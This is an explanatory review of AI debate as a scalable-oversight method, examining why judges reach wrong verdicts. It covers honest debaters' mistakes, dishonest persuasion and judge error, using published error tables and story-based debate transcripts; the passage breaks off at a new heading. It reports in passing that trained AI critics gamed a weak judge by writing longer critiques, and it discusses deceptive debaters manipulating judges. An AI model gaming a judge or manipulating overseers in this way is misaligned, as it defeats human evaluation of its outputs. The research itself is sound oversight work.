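# Honest Debater Mistakes as a Cause of Judge Error in AI Debate

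## What an honest debater's mistake is and how it can cost a debate

Debate is a form of scalable oversight, in which people or weaker models supervise AI systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are. Two debaters argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks an answer. In most experiments, one debater defends the correct answer and the other defends a wrong one, so researchers can count how often the judge picks correctly. The judge may pick wrongly because the debater with the correct answer argued it badly.

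### Why listen to two debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes the method and uses choosing a holiday as its running example. Someone asks an AI system where to go, and it answers "Alaska". The person cannot tell whether a better destination exists without going through all of them. A second system, which gains only by beating the first, says "Bali", which sounds warmer. The first system then has a reason to mention that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second to reply that expedited service takes two weeks. The judge compares two claims at a time, and the debaters do the searching because they win by finding flaws in each other's claims.

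Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question, and the claim may hold in some settings and fail in others. It also depends on someone refuting the lie. If the debater for Alaska never thinks of the passport problem, the judge chooses Bali, and nothing in the transcript shows that an argument was missing.

### How an experiment runs

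In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead and make one side argue for a wrong one, because if the correct side can beat any liar, honesty is the winning strategy. They also need a judge who is weaker than the debaters, so they usually give the debaters information that the judge lacks, as Irving and colleagues suggested. This difference in knowledge stands in for a difference in reasoning ability.

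*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this built at New York University, which later researchers adapted. The question concerns a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters, which the debaters can read and the judge cannot. The judge sees the question and two answers, one correct and one wrong but tempting. Because the story is fiction, guessing hardly helps, and in 91% of the sessions the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Each debater is randomly assigned an answer to defend. Both write opening statements without seeing each other's, and then the judge and the debaters take turns. A debater can write up to 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 of verbatim quotation. The software highlights real quotations, so the judge can trust those, but anything else a debater writes may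 be false. Together the debaters can quote about 1.8% of the story in a round.

On every turn, the judge gives a probability for each answer and then either stops or asks for another round. The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge scores −1 for ending with 50% on the correct answer, −0.15 for 90%, and −3.3 for 10%. Another round is worthwhile only if the judge expects to learn more than 0.05 bits from it. Each debater scores log₂ of the probability on their own answer. A wrong verdict is a final decision that gives the wrong answer the higher probability.

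*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design, with language models as the debaters, three fixed rounds and 150 words per argument. AI judges did worse when the debaters could argue but not use verified quotes, because the side with the wrong answer could then lie more easily. They did much better when the debaters could only quote. Quotations therefore help the side with the correct answer, so choosing them poorly is a serious mistake for that side.

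Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single advocate who has a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's character limits so that the judge received as much text per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which one system of unknown reliability tries to please one person. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also found an advantage for debate without a hidden source. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they asked non-experts about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before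 and 48.8% after).

Some protocols don't assign sides. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer gives its own answer and a critic decides whether to dispute it, so neither has to defend a position it would reject.

### What "honest" means here

The honest debater is the one arguing for the correct answer, and the dishonest debater is the one arguing for the wrong answer. The names don't describe how the debaters behave, so an honest debater can still misquote, exaggerate or lie. While arguing for the correct answer, at least one human debater at New York University lied on purpose because it seemed the best way to win.

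The honest debater also doesn't have to believe the answer it defends. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded which side four language models favoured on 145 moral and opinion questions and then had them debate. The models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they favoured. Those questions had no correct answers, so it is a guess, though a plausible one, that the result extends to factual debates. If it does, a model in the honest seat that believes the other answer will probably argue less well than usual, and a reader of the transcript will take this for carelessness.

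### The kinds of honest mistake

An honest mistake is an avoidable choice by the honest debater that lowers the judge's belief in the correct answer. Take an invented story in which Halloran, a miner on a distant moon, turns down a berth on the ship home. The question is why. The correct answer is that Halloran knows the ship is unsafe, and the wrong one is that Halloran is hiding from creditors on Earth. The honest debater can go wrong in at least five ways:

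- Missing the key evidence: the debater never quotes the paragraph in which Halloran reads the inspection log and finds two failed hull seals.
- Overclaiming: the debater writes that Halloran has never had money troubles, and the opponent produces a creditor's letter.
- Misreading the source: the debater credits Halloran with a remark about bad seals that the cook made about another ship.
- Not answering the opponent: the opponent leans on the creditor's letter for two rounds, and the debater never mentions that Halloran has since paid the debt.
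- Spending the space or turns badly: the debater uses the last of the quotation allowance on a line the judge has already read.

Some of these mistakes hurt a debater beyond the point they concern. Michael and colleagues saw judges turn strongly against a debater whom the opponent had caught in an obvious lie, so a single overclaim can discredit the true statements around it. Failing to reply also hurts, because a claim becomes more believable when the opponent doesn't refute it, even if no quotation supports it. A judge may therefore read a forgotten reply as a concession.

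Only avoidable errors count as honest debater mistakes, because an honest debater may argue about as well as anyone could and still lose when the correct answer is difficult to demonstrate with quotations. Khan and colleagues labeled such cases separately and found them in 26% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict.

### Three explanations of a wrong verdict

The explanation of judge error most favorable to debate is that the honest debater had a winning case and failed to make it. The best support comes from Khan and colleagues, whose human judges decided wrongly in 12% of debates. The researchers read each of these transcripts alongside the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story. The honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of them and had not responded adequately to its opponent in 26%. It often left out a line from the story that plainly proved the correct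 answer or disproved the opponent's claim. If this explanation is right, the protocol is sound but the debaters are weak. However, the labels overlap, and each shows only that a mistake occurred, not that it caused the wrong verdict.

The rival account is that the dishonest debater wins through skill at making a wrong answer look right to the judge. In its strong form, the honest debater would have lost even by playing well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI-written debates about detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or anchoring (getting the judge to fix on an early piece of information) and left the other side's speeches unchanged. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used the technique (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). This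 is good evidence that style alone can move a judge, but weaker evidence that it would do so against a competent opponent, because the unaltered side never had the chance to point out the trick. A clearer case of dishonest skill would be an obfuscated argument, which is long and contains a flaw that even a competent opponent cannot locate.

A judge can also have everything needed to decide correctly and still get it wrong. Irving and colleagues worried about this from the start, since people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Elasky and colleagues saw a version of it in AI judges. In the pairings where debate did not help, the judges checked the proposed answer much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's objection as testimony to summarise. Liu and colleagues found that only 30% of their participants could say which side had used a rhetorical technique,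 even when asked directly after the verdict. Their judges were also right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which looks like a fault no debater could have corrected. But the study used four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so part of that gap may only mean that two of the stories were harder.

Khan and colleagues raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98% by combining several people's judgments on the same question, weighted by confidence. They did not establish whether this worked by cancelling out the judges' errors or the honest debaters' mistakes.

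### Why the cause matters

Any of these causes could produce the same rate of wrong verdicts, but how that rate changes as AI systems improve will depend on the cause. Michael and colleagues expect honest mistakes to go away as debaters gain skill. If these mistakes cause most wrong verdicts, training debaters to find evidence and answer objections should make debate more reliable. The same training could also make deception succeed more often. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions before a weaker AI judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a real error. A tight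 limit also makes wasted words more damaging to an honest debater's case.

A questioner at the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* worried that rewarding debaters for winning will also reward manipulation. The speaker replied that one has to rely on the other debater to point it out. The safety of a system trained this way therefore depends heavily on how competent and alert the honest debater is.

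Researchers can also see honest debaters' mistakes more easily than dishonest debaters' mistakes. A reader who has the story can spot a quotation that an honest debater missed. Michael and colleagues point out that to spot a dishonest debater's mistake, the reader has to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it. Present-day debaters may therefore be missing deceptions that would win, and counting errors in lost debates would not reveal them.

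### A test of cause

An honest debater's mistakes caused a wrong verdict if the judge would have decided correctly had the debater played better and all else stayed the same. Finding a mistake in the transcript is not enough, because it may have made no difference. The question, the judge, the space limits and the opponent's ability stay fixed, but the opponent's exact words can change, since better play would draw different replies. The better play must have been available to this debater, with the same source and the same number of characters. A debater with perfect foresight might win almost any debate, so using that standard would attribute almost every wrong verdict to the honest side's mistakes. The comparison must also cover the debater's play as a whole, because two mistakes may each be enough to lose the debate, and correcting only one would then not change the verdict.

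The same test works for the other explanations if we substitute a less skilled opponent or a more careful judge instead of a better honest debater. Applying any of these tests to a real transcript takes guesswork. Irving and colleagues note that an amateur can easily see who won a game of Go but has trouble saying which moves were mistakes, even with the whole game on the board.

Suppose Halloran's case is debated, and the judge starts at 50% on the correct answer, that the ship is unsafe. The honest debater first quotes a passage in which Halloran looks uneasily at the ship and touches frost on the inside of its hatch. The judge moves to 60%. The dishonest debater quotes the creditor's letter and adds that anyone who thought the ship would kill its passengers would warn them, and that Halloran warns nobody. The judge drops to 45%. The honest debater spends the next turn repeating that Halloran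 looked uneasy. The dishonest debater asks why, if the ship is so dangerous, the other side cannot quote one line about its condition. The judge ends the debate there, at 35%.

If the honest debater had quoted the inspection log, the judge would almost certainly have decided correctly. A less skilled opponent who only quoted the letter would not have pulled the judge below 50%. A more careful judge would have wondered about frost inside a hatch, or accepted the 0.05 penalty for another round and asked about the seals. Any one of these changes would have corrected the verdict by itself, so the honest debater's mistake, the dishonest debater's skill and the judge's lack of care all pass the test for being a cause of the loss. Across many such debates, the shares of blame can therefore add up to well over 100%.

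If the judge had instead assumed from the beginning that people in stories run from their debts, and would have dismissed the inspection log as Halloran's excuse, then leaving out the log would not have caused the loss. The honest debater would still have left out the best evidence, and anyone coding the transcript would still mark that as a mistake.

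## What coders found in the wrong verdicts of the New York University study

In 2023 Michael and colleagues reviewed every debate between people that their judges had got wrong and tagged what had happened in each. They attributed 11 of the errors (46%) to mistakes by the honest debater.

### The people and the questions

All nineteen participants both debated and judged. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. Competitive debate trains people to argue, but it may not train them to find the relevant paragraph in a long story.

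The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The researchers kept questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every reader with unlimited time got right. They then dropped questions that could be answered from a sentence or two of context, so one well-chosen quotation would rarely win a debate. Participants earned an hourly wage regardless of their score and competed on leaderboards. After each debate, they learned the correct answer and filled in a form about how it had gone.

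Judges decided correctly in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the team devised consultancy in June, four months after data collection began, and the mix of participants had changed by then. The difference in accuracy remained statistically significant after controlling for who was judging, but barely (p = 0.049).

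Michael and colleagues estimated from debaters' ratings of the questions that even an ideal judge would score about 92.5%. The debaters, who knew the stories, rated about 10% of the questions as entirely arguable and thought the official answer was more likely wrong than right for another 3%.

### The error table

Four of the researchers analysed the errors, and all four had also debated and judged in the experiment. They tagged only sessions with human debaters, leaving out a parallel set with GPT-4. They could give one session several tags.

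The published table gives percentages rather than counts, but readers can infer the counts from them. An accuracy of 84% in 154 debates leaves 24 or 25 wrong verdicts, and every percentage in the debate column matches a whole number out of 24. Every percentage in the consultancy column is a multiple of four, which fits 25 wrong verdicts in 96 consultancies.

| Coders' heading | Tag | Meaning | Wrong debates (of 24) | Wrong consultancies (of 25) |
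|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Bad question | The question assumes something false, or the official answer is plainly wrong | 3 (13%) | 1 (4%) |
| Judge | Inattentiveness | The judge misses a clear argument by the honest debater | 9 (38%) | 5 (20%) |
| Judge | Misled by intuition | The dishonest debater plays to a false intuition of the judge's | 7 (29%) | 6 (24%) |
| Judge | Ended too early | The judge stops after one round | 6 (25%) | 2 (8%) |
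| Judge | Misinterpreted question | The judge misreads the question | 4 (17%) | 1 (4%) |
| Judge | Overweights honest debater style | The judge goes by superficial behaviour | 3 (13%) | 2 (8%) |
| Judge | Last-minute swing | The judge changes sides and stops at once | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| Judge | Bias or pathos | Rhetoric and style win the judge over | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Judge | Cannot extract key evidence | A dishonest consultant keeps the key evidence back | no entry | 13 (52%) |
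| Honest debater | Suboptimal evidence use | The debater leaves out important evidence when it matters | 11 (46%) | 5 (20%) |
| Honest debater | Honest debater lies | The debater says something false and gets caught | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| Honest debater | Debate is confusing | Even an attentive judge would struggle to follow | 1 (4%) | 1 (4%) |
| Honest debater | Lack of clash | The debater does not respond to the opponent | 5 (21%) | 0 |
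| Subtle | Focuses on semantics | The question turns on slight differences in meaning | 2 (8%) | 0 |
| Subtle | Correct answer is implicit | The answer needs large inferences beyond the text | 1 (4%) | 2 (8%) |

### How many losses involve an honest mistake

The 46% figure for poor evidence use is imprecise because it comes from only 24 losses. If these debates are a fair sample of the ones such debaters would lose, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 65% (a 95% interval).

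The 46% also covers only poor evidence use, one of four rows about the honest debater, which together contain 19 tags. If the other eight tags all fell on debates already tagged for poor evidence use, the honest debater made a mistake in 11 debates. If no debate had two of these tags, the number is 19. The share of the 24 losses with any honest-debater tag is therefore between 46% and 79%, and in at least five losses the coders tagged no mistake by the honest debater.

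The coders' headings don't quite match the three explanations of judge error. They filed "misled by intuition" under judge errors, but they defined it as a dishonest debater working out what the judge is inclined to believe and building a case on it. That is dishonest skill, even though a judge without the intuition would not have fallen for it. "Bias or pathos" is also dishonest skill if the rhetoric came from the dishonest side. Sorting the rows this way gives the following ranges, which are wide because the tags overlap.

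| Explanation | Tags | Wrong debates with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Suboptimal evidence use, lack of clash, honest debater lies, debate is confusing | 11 to 19 (46–79%) |
| Dishonest skill | Misled by intuition, bias or pathos | 7 to 9 (29–38%) |
| Judge | Inattentiveness, ended too early, misinterpreted question, overweights style, last-minute swing | 9 to 24 (38–100%) |
| Question | Bad question, semantics, implicit answer | 3 to 6 (13–25%) |

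These ranges don't show whether mistakes by honest debaters or mistakes by judges were involved in more of the losses. The judge may have made a mistake in all 24 debates. Only the honest debater made a mistake in at most 15 of them, and possibly in none.

The inattentiveness row is the strongest evidence against mainly blaming honest debaters. In nine debates, the honest debater made a clear argument and the judge missed it. Six debates also complicate the count of honest debaters' mistakes because the judge ended them after the opening statements. The honest debater then had no chance to answer the opponent or produce a missing passage. If any of those six are also tagged for poor evidence or lack of clash, the judge is partly to blame for that problem.

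Some of the wrong verdicts may have come from questions with no clear answer rather than from mistakes by debaters or judges. A ceiling of 92.5% on accuracy implies about 12 wrong verdicts in 154 debates even with an ideal judge, but the coders blamed the question in six at most, so they may have blamed debaters and judges for some of the others. On the other hand, if some questions were unwinnable, repeated debates on the same question should tend to end the same way. Michael and colleagues found no sign of this, though they had only about 1.5 debates per question. The ceiling may also be too low, since debaters can often guess which answer the question's author intended even when they disagree with it.

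### Evidence that never reached the judge

In 13 of the 25 wrong consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Only the consultant has read the story, and a consultant defending the wrong answer wants to keep the decisive passage hidden. The judge can ask for evidence for the other answer, but participants noted in a feedback session that a dishonest consultant can reply that the story contains none. Dishonest human consultants won 40% of the time.

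The coders had no such entry for debates, but part of that difference comes from how they classified errors. When a decisive passage stays hidden in a debate, the honest debater could have quoted it, so the coders record poor evidence use by the honest side. The effect on the judge is much the same, because the passage that would have settled the question never appears. The two failures also make up similar shares of the wrong verdicts, at 46% in debates and 52% in consultancies. They differ more as a share of all sessions, at 11 of 154 debates (7%) and 13 of 96 consultancies (14%). An opponent's presence may have halved the problem, though with so few cases the gap could be chance.

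However, Michael and colleagues expect debate to improve and consultancy to get worse as the experts become more capable. A more skilled honest debater should find and quote the passage more often, while a more skilled dishonest consultant should more often succeed in hiding it from the judge.

### Later attempts to code losses

Khan and colleagues used nearly the same coding scheme in 2024, with AI debaters and human judges. Their percentages are consistent with 57 wrong debates, more than twice as many as in the 2023 study. The honest debater used evidence poorly in 67% of these, the judge was inattentive in 25%, and intuition misled the judge in only 5%. In their consultancies, 74% of the errors involved a judge who could not extract the key evidence. The general pattern matched the 2023 study, but honest debaters' mistakes played a larger role.

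The rise from 46% to 67% could have occurred without the AI debaters missing more evidence, because honest mistakes make up a larger share of wrong verdicts when other causes become rarer. The number of rounds was fixed, so no judge could lose by stopping early. Khan and colleagues also note that models trained on human feedback tend towards honesty and argue poorly for wrong answers, which may have reduced losses from clever deception.

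Mistakes by the honest debater can matter much less on other tasks. Researchers examined 24 debates that a strong AI judge decided wrongly, half on logic problems and half on questions about common misconceptions. They attributed 12 of the losses to the judge's faulty logic and only three to poor play by the honest debater. On the logic problems, the honest debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's case, but the judge failed to use it. These debates had no hidden story, so the honest debater had no passage to overlook.

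Liu and colleagues instead coded the reasons that 242 judges gave for their verdicts in a detective-story experiment. The most common reason, given by 92 judges, was opportunity or alibi, while 17 judges mainly assessed the two sides' arguments. The codebook has no category for debater mistakes, so their results can't be used to confirm or contradict the 2023 table.

### Would better debaters have won?

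Some of the 2023 mistakes look avoidable. The two debaters together used an average of 362 of the 500 quoted characters available per round, so an honest debater who left out a key passage usually had room for it. One of the researchers later wrote on a forum that debaters can easily miss the best quotations and that the best argument is often not obvious. A debater who could reread the whole story before every turn should miss fewer good quotations. But in a talk that same year, the group doubted that much easy improvement remained on these stories after many months of intensive work.

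A larger problem is that the coders tagged only the debates that judges got wrong, so nobody knows how often honest debaters left out important evidence in the 130 debates that judges got right. If they did so in 60 of those, the rate would be 46%, the same as in the debates judges got wrong, and leaving out evidence would have no connection with losing. If they did so in only 26 (20%), judges would have gone wrong in 11 of the 37 debates with missing evidence (30%) and in 13 of the other 117 (11%). In that second case, if the missing evidence caused the whole difference, supplying it would have prevented about seven of the 24 wrong verdicts and raised accuracy from 84% to 89%. Even if supplying it would have prevented all 11, accuracy would have reached only 92%.

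Some indirect evidence suggests that debates the honest side won also had plenty of faults. On a five-point scale, judges of human debates gave an average of 2.5 both for the quality of the evidence and for how well the debaters responded to each other. Since most of these debates ended in correct verdicts, mediocre evidence and patchy replies must have been common when the honest side won. The averages cover both debaters, though, and the honest ones may have scored higher. Debaters also rated how well each side had used the evidence in the story. Comparing these ratings between won and lost debates would give a rough base rate, but the debaters gave them after learning who had won, which could easily have biased them.

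Elasky and colleagues reviewed both correct and wrong verdicts from debates in which AI judges assessed solutions to programming problems. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, independently checked the solution in 31% of the correct debate verdicts they reviewed and in none of the wrong ones. It reached the other 69% of those correct verdicts without checking, so skipping the check was often harmless. Without the correct verdicts for comparison, a reader might have blamed every error on the failure to check.

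The coders of the 2023 debates also knew how each debate had ended, so they could search the story for the passage that would have answered the judge's last doubt. The honest debater had to choose quotations before knowing which point would decide the verdict. A coder can therefore find a "missed" passage in almost any lost debate, including some where leaving it out was sensible at the time.

Coders could not find mistakes that lost the dishonest side a debate, because the dishonest side won all 24 of the debates they coded. Any such mistakes are in the 130 debates that nobody coded. Coding those would not fully solve the problem, because the coders would still have to think up the lies that nobody tried. Michael and colleagues concede that their debaters may have overlooked strong dishonest strategies or given up too easily, and that these failures may partly explain the high accuracy.

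Their prediction that honest debaters' mistakes will disappear with skill is therefore safer than their prediction that accuracy will rise. They expect dishonest debaters to improve as well and ask for experiments on how the balance between the two changes.

### How much depended on the judge

The same researcher told a sceptical reader on the forum that "silly mistakes by judges and debaters" largely explained the gap between 84% and perfect accuracy. Faulty questions explained some of the rest. The researcher thought many of the consultancy errors would be harder to train away, because in consultancy the judge has to outwit the consultant.

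The best evidence that the judges were at fault is how much their accuracy varied. The two most accurate judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. At the overall error rate, they would have gotten between five and six wrong. Every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. The honest debaters in these judges' debates came from the same small group as in the other debates and presumably missed quotations about as often. If so, a good judge could usually reach the correct answer anyway.

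However, the researchers picked out these two judges after seeing the results. If they had named two judges of average ability in advance, the probability that both would have perfect records would have been about 0.2%. But if eight such judges each decided 18 debates, the probability that at least two would have perfect records is about 5%. Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates differences between judges from chance. It implies that a judge one standard deviation above average would be right in about 90% of human debates, and a judge one standard deviation below average in about 80%. This difference is real but too small to explain the perfect records without some luck.

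Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their judges before the main experiment. They started with 30 people and kept 21, based on how often each agreed with the others and how well they explained their decisions. When the researchers later checked accuracy, ranking the judges by it gave much the same order as ranking them by agreement. This suggests that some people are reliably better at judging and that experimenters can identify them without knowing the correct answers.

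Judges' impatience and overconfidence contributed to their errors in the 2023 study. In eight of the 24 debates they got wrong, the judge stopped either after one round or immediately after changing sides. Michael and colleagues had set the penalty for another round low enough that a judge at 90% confidence would gain from continuing even if it added only two percentage points. They suspect that judges still stopped early because another round took time and effort. Judges who reported at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. The researchers suggest requiring another round after the first one and after any change of mind. In those eight debates, this would at least have given the honest debater a chance to reply.

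A better way to separate the judge's errors from the debaters' would be to show several new judges the transcript of a debate that ended in a wrong verdict. If most of them chose the correct answer, the original judge was probably at fault. If nearly all of them chose the wrong one, the fault would lie with the debaters or the question. Khan and colleagues had several judges for each question, but they generated a new debate for each judge, so the arguments changed along with the judge.

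## Four debates read turn by turn

Error tags show which mistakes occurred in lost debates, but not how those mistakes led to the loss. Michael and colleagues published complete transcripts, and because the stories are in the public domain, anyone can check what the honest debater might have quoted instead. Three of the four debates below come from a set that the researchers call cherry-picked. The remaining one, discussed second, was drawn at random along with four other human debates, and it was the only one of those five to end in a wrong verdict. These four debates can show how honest debaters' mistakes work, but not how often they happen. Unless stated otherwise, a judge's percentage below is the probability assigned to the correct answer. Judges started at 50% in all four debates.

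### A thin opening and an early stop

Fleming's *The Avenger* (1944) opens with the scene that happens last, in which the narrator, Robert, is in a room with the body of a scientist named Peter Karson. The story goes back to an alien invasion of Earth and Peter's plan to breed a mutant superhuman who could defeat the invaders. Robert is that superhuman. Near the end, he tells Peter that a being of logic has no reason to side with humans, then kills him to prevent a return to Earth.

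The question was what we can understand about the opening scene by the end of the passage. The correct answer was that Robert, despite being logical, feels emotional about killing Peter. The wrong answer was that cold logic has won Robert over completely. The honest debater quoted Robert's description of emptiness and the tear on his cheek, and added a line about his superior brain. The dishonest debater summarised the plot and quoted Robert's speech about being a creature of logic. The judge objected that the honest side relied on early information, moved to 30% and ended the debate, expecting no follow-up.

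The honest debater could have met this objection with one sentence saying that Robert sheds the tear after making the speech about logic. They had used only about 440 of the 750 characters allowed, and about 130 of the 250 allowed for quotations, so they also had room to quote Robert's "strange, disturbing sensations". The point was easy to foresee, because the question was about the opening scene as seen from the end. A better opening argument would probably have changed the verdict, though it might not have, since a good opponent would have quoted Robert's doubt that the emptiness is what Peter would call an emotion.

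The judge deserves at least as much blame as the honest debater. The dishonest debater had stated that the story jumps back to the past after the opening scene, so the judge already had the fact that answered the objection. The judge also had little reason to avoid another round. At 70% confidence in an answer, another round is worth the 0.05 penalty if it is likely to raise that confidence to about 74%. The dishonest debater contributed least to the error. Their summary was competent, but they quoted Robert saying "It was I who had changed", which if anything supports the other answer.

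### A misreading that the judge called a lie

In Haley's *Jupiter's Joke* (1954), a court offers the smuggler Casey Ritter a pardon if he obtains an anti-gravity secret from the scorpion-like inhabitants of Jupiter. He chooses prison, where a fellow prisoner, Pard Hoskins, tells him about stolen emeralds that the scorpions' queen would love to have. Casey then agrees to trade them for the secret. The question was what the title means. The correct answer was that the supposedly deadly creatures Casey must face are less dangerous than people think. The wrong answer was that the scorpions are tricking Casey and plan to steal the emeralds and demand a ransom.

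The honest debater's opening statement contained two errors. It said that Pard had hidden the emeralds on Jupiter, when Pard had hidden them on Mars and Casey was bringing them along. It also said that Casey learns on the trip that the scorpions are "not ferocious", but Pard says this earlier, in prison. The judge could see where in the story each quotation came from, noticed that this one came before the trip, and lowered their confidence in the honest debater's answer to 35%.

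In the second round, the dishonest debater quoted the line about Mars and accused the honest debater of lying. The honest debater immediately admitted the error, explained that they had read too quickly, and pointed out that nothing in the story suggested a ransom. The judge returned to 50% but asked the honest debater to "reconcile the lie", even though they had just admitted the error.

In the third round, the dishonest debater suggested that the trick was bringing Casey to the queen's palace under the pretence of a deal. The honest debater admitted the emerald mistake again, described a friendly scorpion and suggested that the joke was ironic. The judge said the honest debater had now been caught in a second flat-out lie, called that reason enough to vote against them, and ended at 10%. The judge may have counted the misplaced remark about ferocity as the first lie, or may have counted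 the emerald mistake twice.

The emerald error was relevant to the question. The honest debater had used it to argue that the scorpions could hardly steal something from Casey if it was already on Jupiter, and the correction removed that argument. But the correction gave the dishonest debater no evidence of a plot, and that debater had conceded that there was no direct evidence of one.

The honest debater also failed to quote two useful passages, and quoted nothing in the final round. In Haley's story, Casey asks the first scorpion for a guided tour to the queen, which contradicts the only trick the dishonest debater described. On the way there, Casey sees other scorpions floating about "in a free and peaceable manner". The honest debater could have quoted this line, which describes something Casey saw on Jupiter, instead of the misplaced remark.

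The honest debater would probably have won with an accurate reading of the story and these two passages. The judge might also have decided correctly after accepting that the admitted error was a mistake, but this is less certain because the judge was at 50% before the last round and thought neither side had explained the joke. The dishonest debater's skill also mattered, since a careless opponent would have missed the error about Mars. But its most damaging move was to quote the story accurately, which took no skill at deception.

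### A lie that the honest debater did not need

Evelyn Kane, the heroine of Harness's *Stalemate in Space* (1949), is a telepath who infiltrates an enemy headquarters to blow up both sides' ships. The commander there, Perat, probes her mind and finds the false memories she has prepared for him. He then has her shoot a prisoner who happens to be her father. The debaters had to describe the relationship between Evelyn and Perat. The correct answer was that Perat trusted Evelyn because she had fooled him, and the wrong one was that he manipulated her because he had probed her true consciousness.

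The honest debater began with the right passage, in which Perat accepts Evelyn at face value because of her false memories, but explained it in only one sentence. The judge wondered how acceptance amounted to trust and moved to 35%. In the second round, the dishonest debater argued that Perat had manipulated Evelyn into killing her father. The honest debater replied well about the mind probe, listing the false memories and quoting a line about her being able to elude the probe while dancing. They then added that a different woman had killed the father and promised to prove it in the next speech.

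The judge's confidence in the honest side rose to 75%. The judge said that side's opening made more sense with more context, but wanted to know who the killer was. In the third round, the honest debater quoted a sentence in which "the woman" holds the gun and claimed that Evelyn was only watching. The judge's confidence fell to 33%. In the last round, the dishonest debater quoted Perat calling Evelyn to the balcony and argued that nobody else was there with him. The honest debater pointed to a later mention of a woman prisoner and said that she was the killer, but in the story that prisoner is Evelyn. The judge's confidence ended at 1%.

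Michael and colleagues report that this honest debater chose to lie, which no instruction had forbidden. The truth would have worked better, because Evelyn's killing of her father does not show that Perat could read her real thoughts. In the third round, the honest debater quoted part of a sentence about her need to set off the explosion, and the next sentence hints that she obeys because she wants Perat to take an interest in her. After the shooting, Perat searches her mind again, and Harness writes, "Apparently he suspected nothing." By conceding the killing and quoting that 32-character sentence, the honest debater could have used the opponent's best evidence to show that Evelyn had fooled Perat.

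The honest debater therefore bears most of the blame. They were ahead at 75% when the judge started asking about the killer, and without the lie the judge would have had little to ask. The opponent only needed to have read the scene to expose it. The judge was right to distrust a debater who kept misdescribing the scene, but that didn't justify 99% confidence in the other answer. The judge had twice noted that the dishonest side lacked evidence about Evelyn's true consciousness, and also that it never answered the line about eluding the probe. A judge who kept to the original question might still have decided correctly.

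The coders tagged only two of the 24 lost debates as ones in which an honest debater said something false and was exposed. This debate and the one about Jupiter both fit that description, so they may be those two.

### Whether to punish every exposed falsehood

Under the original debate proposal, as Michael and colleagues describe it, judges were to vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie. If lies are easier to refute than truths, this rule gives a debater facing a capable opponent a strong reason not to lie. The judge can also place more trust in statements the opponent doesn't challenge.

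The rule of automatic defeat works less well when honest debaters make mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that opponents catch dishonest debaters saying something false in 40% of debates and honest debaters in 10%, and that these events are independent. If exactly one debater is caught, the odds are 6 to 1 that it is the dishonest one. A judge who began at 50% should then give the caught debater's answer a probability of about 14%. If opponents caught honest debaters in only 1% of debates, the figure would be about 1.5%. Automatic defeat is therefore close to correct when honest debaters almost never make mistakes, but it discards information when they sometimes misread a story.

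Michael and colleagues relaxed the rule because their debaters could make such mistakes and because a judge can't always tell whether someone has lied. They also wanted to see what norms the participants would develop. They asked judges only to estimate which answer the question's author had marked as correct. Judges still tended to punish obvious lies, so the honest debater in the Jupiter debate lost despite the change.

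A strict rule, announced in advance, would probably have helped in the debate about Evelyn. The honest debater had a good case without the lie and might not have risked it. In the Jupiter debate, the rule would have produced the same wrong verdict and given the judge an official reason for it. It would also reward dishonest debaters for hunting for small errors instead of defending their answer, or for persuading the judge that a true statement was a lie. Michael and colleagues saw at least some wrong verdicts in which the judge had been persuaded that a true statement was a lie.

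As a compromise, the judge could forgive errors that a debater admits. This would have suited the Jupiter debate, but it would also let a dishonest debater try out falsehoods and withdraw only those that the opponent caught. The judge could limit this by still discarding every argument that depended on an admitted error. Michael and colleagues expect a heavy penalty to become more useful as debaters improve, and suggest letting judges announce one at the start. The illustration above supports this expectation, provided that the improvement makes honest debaters more accurate and not just more persuasive.

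### A recovery from 30%

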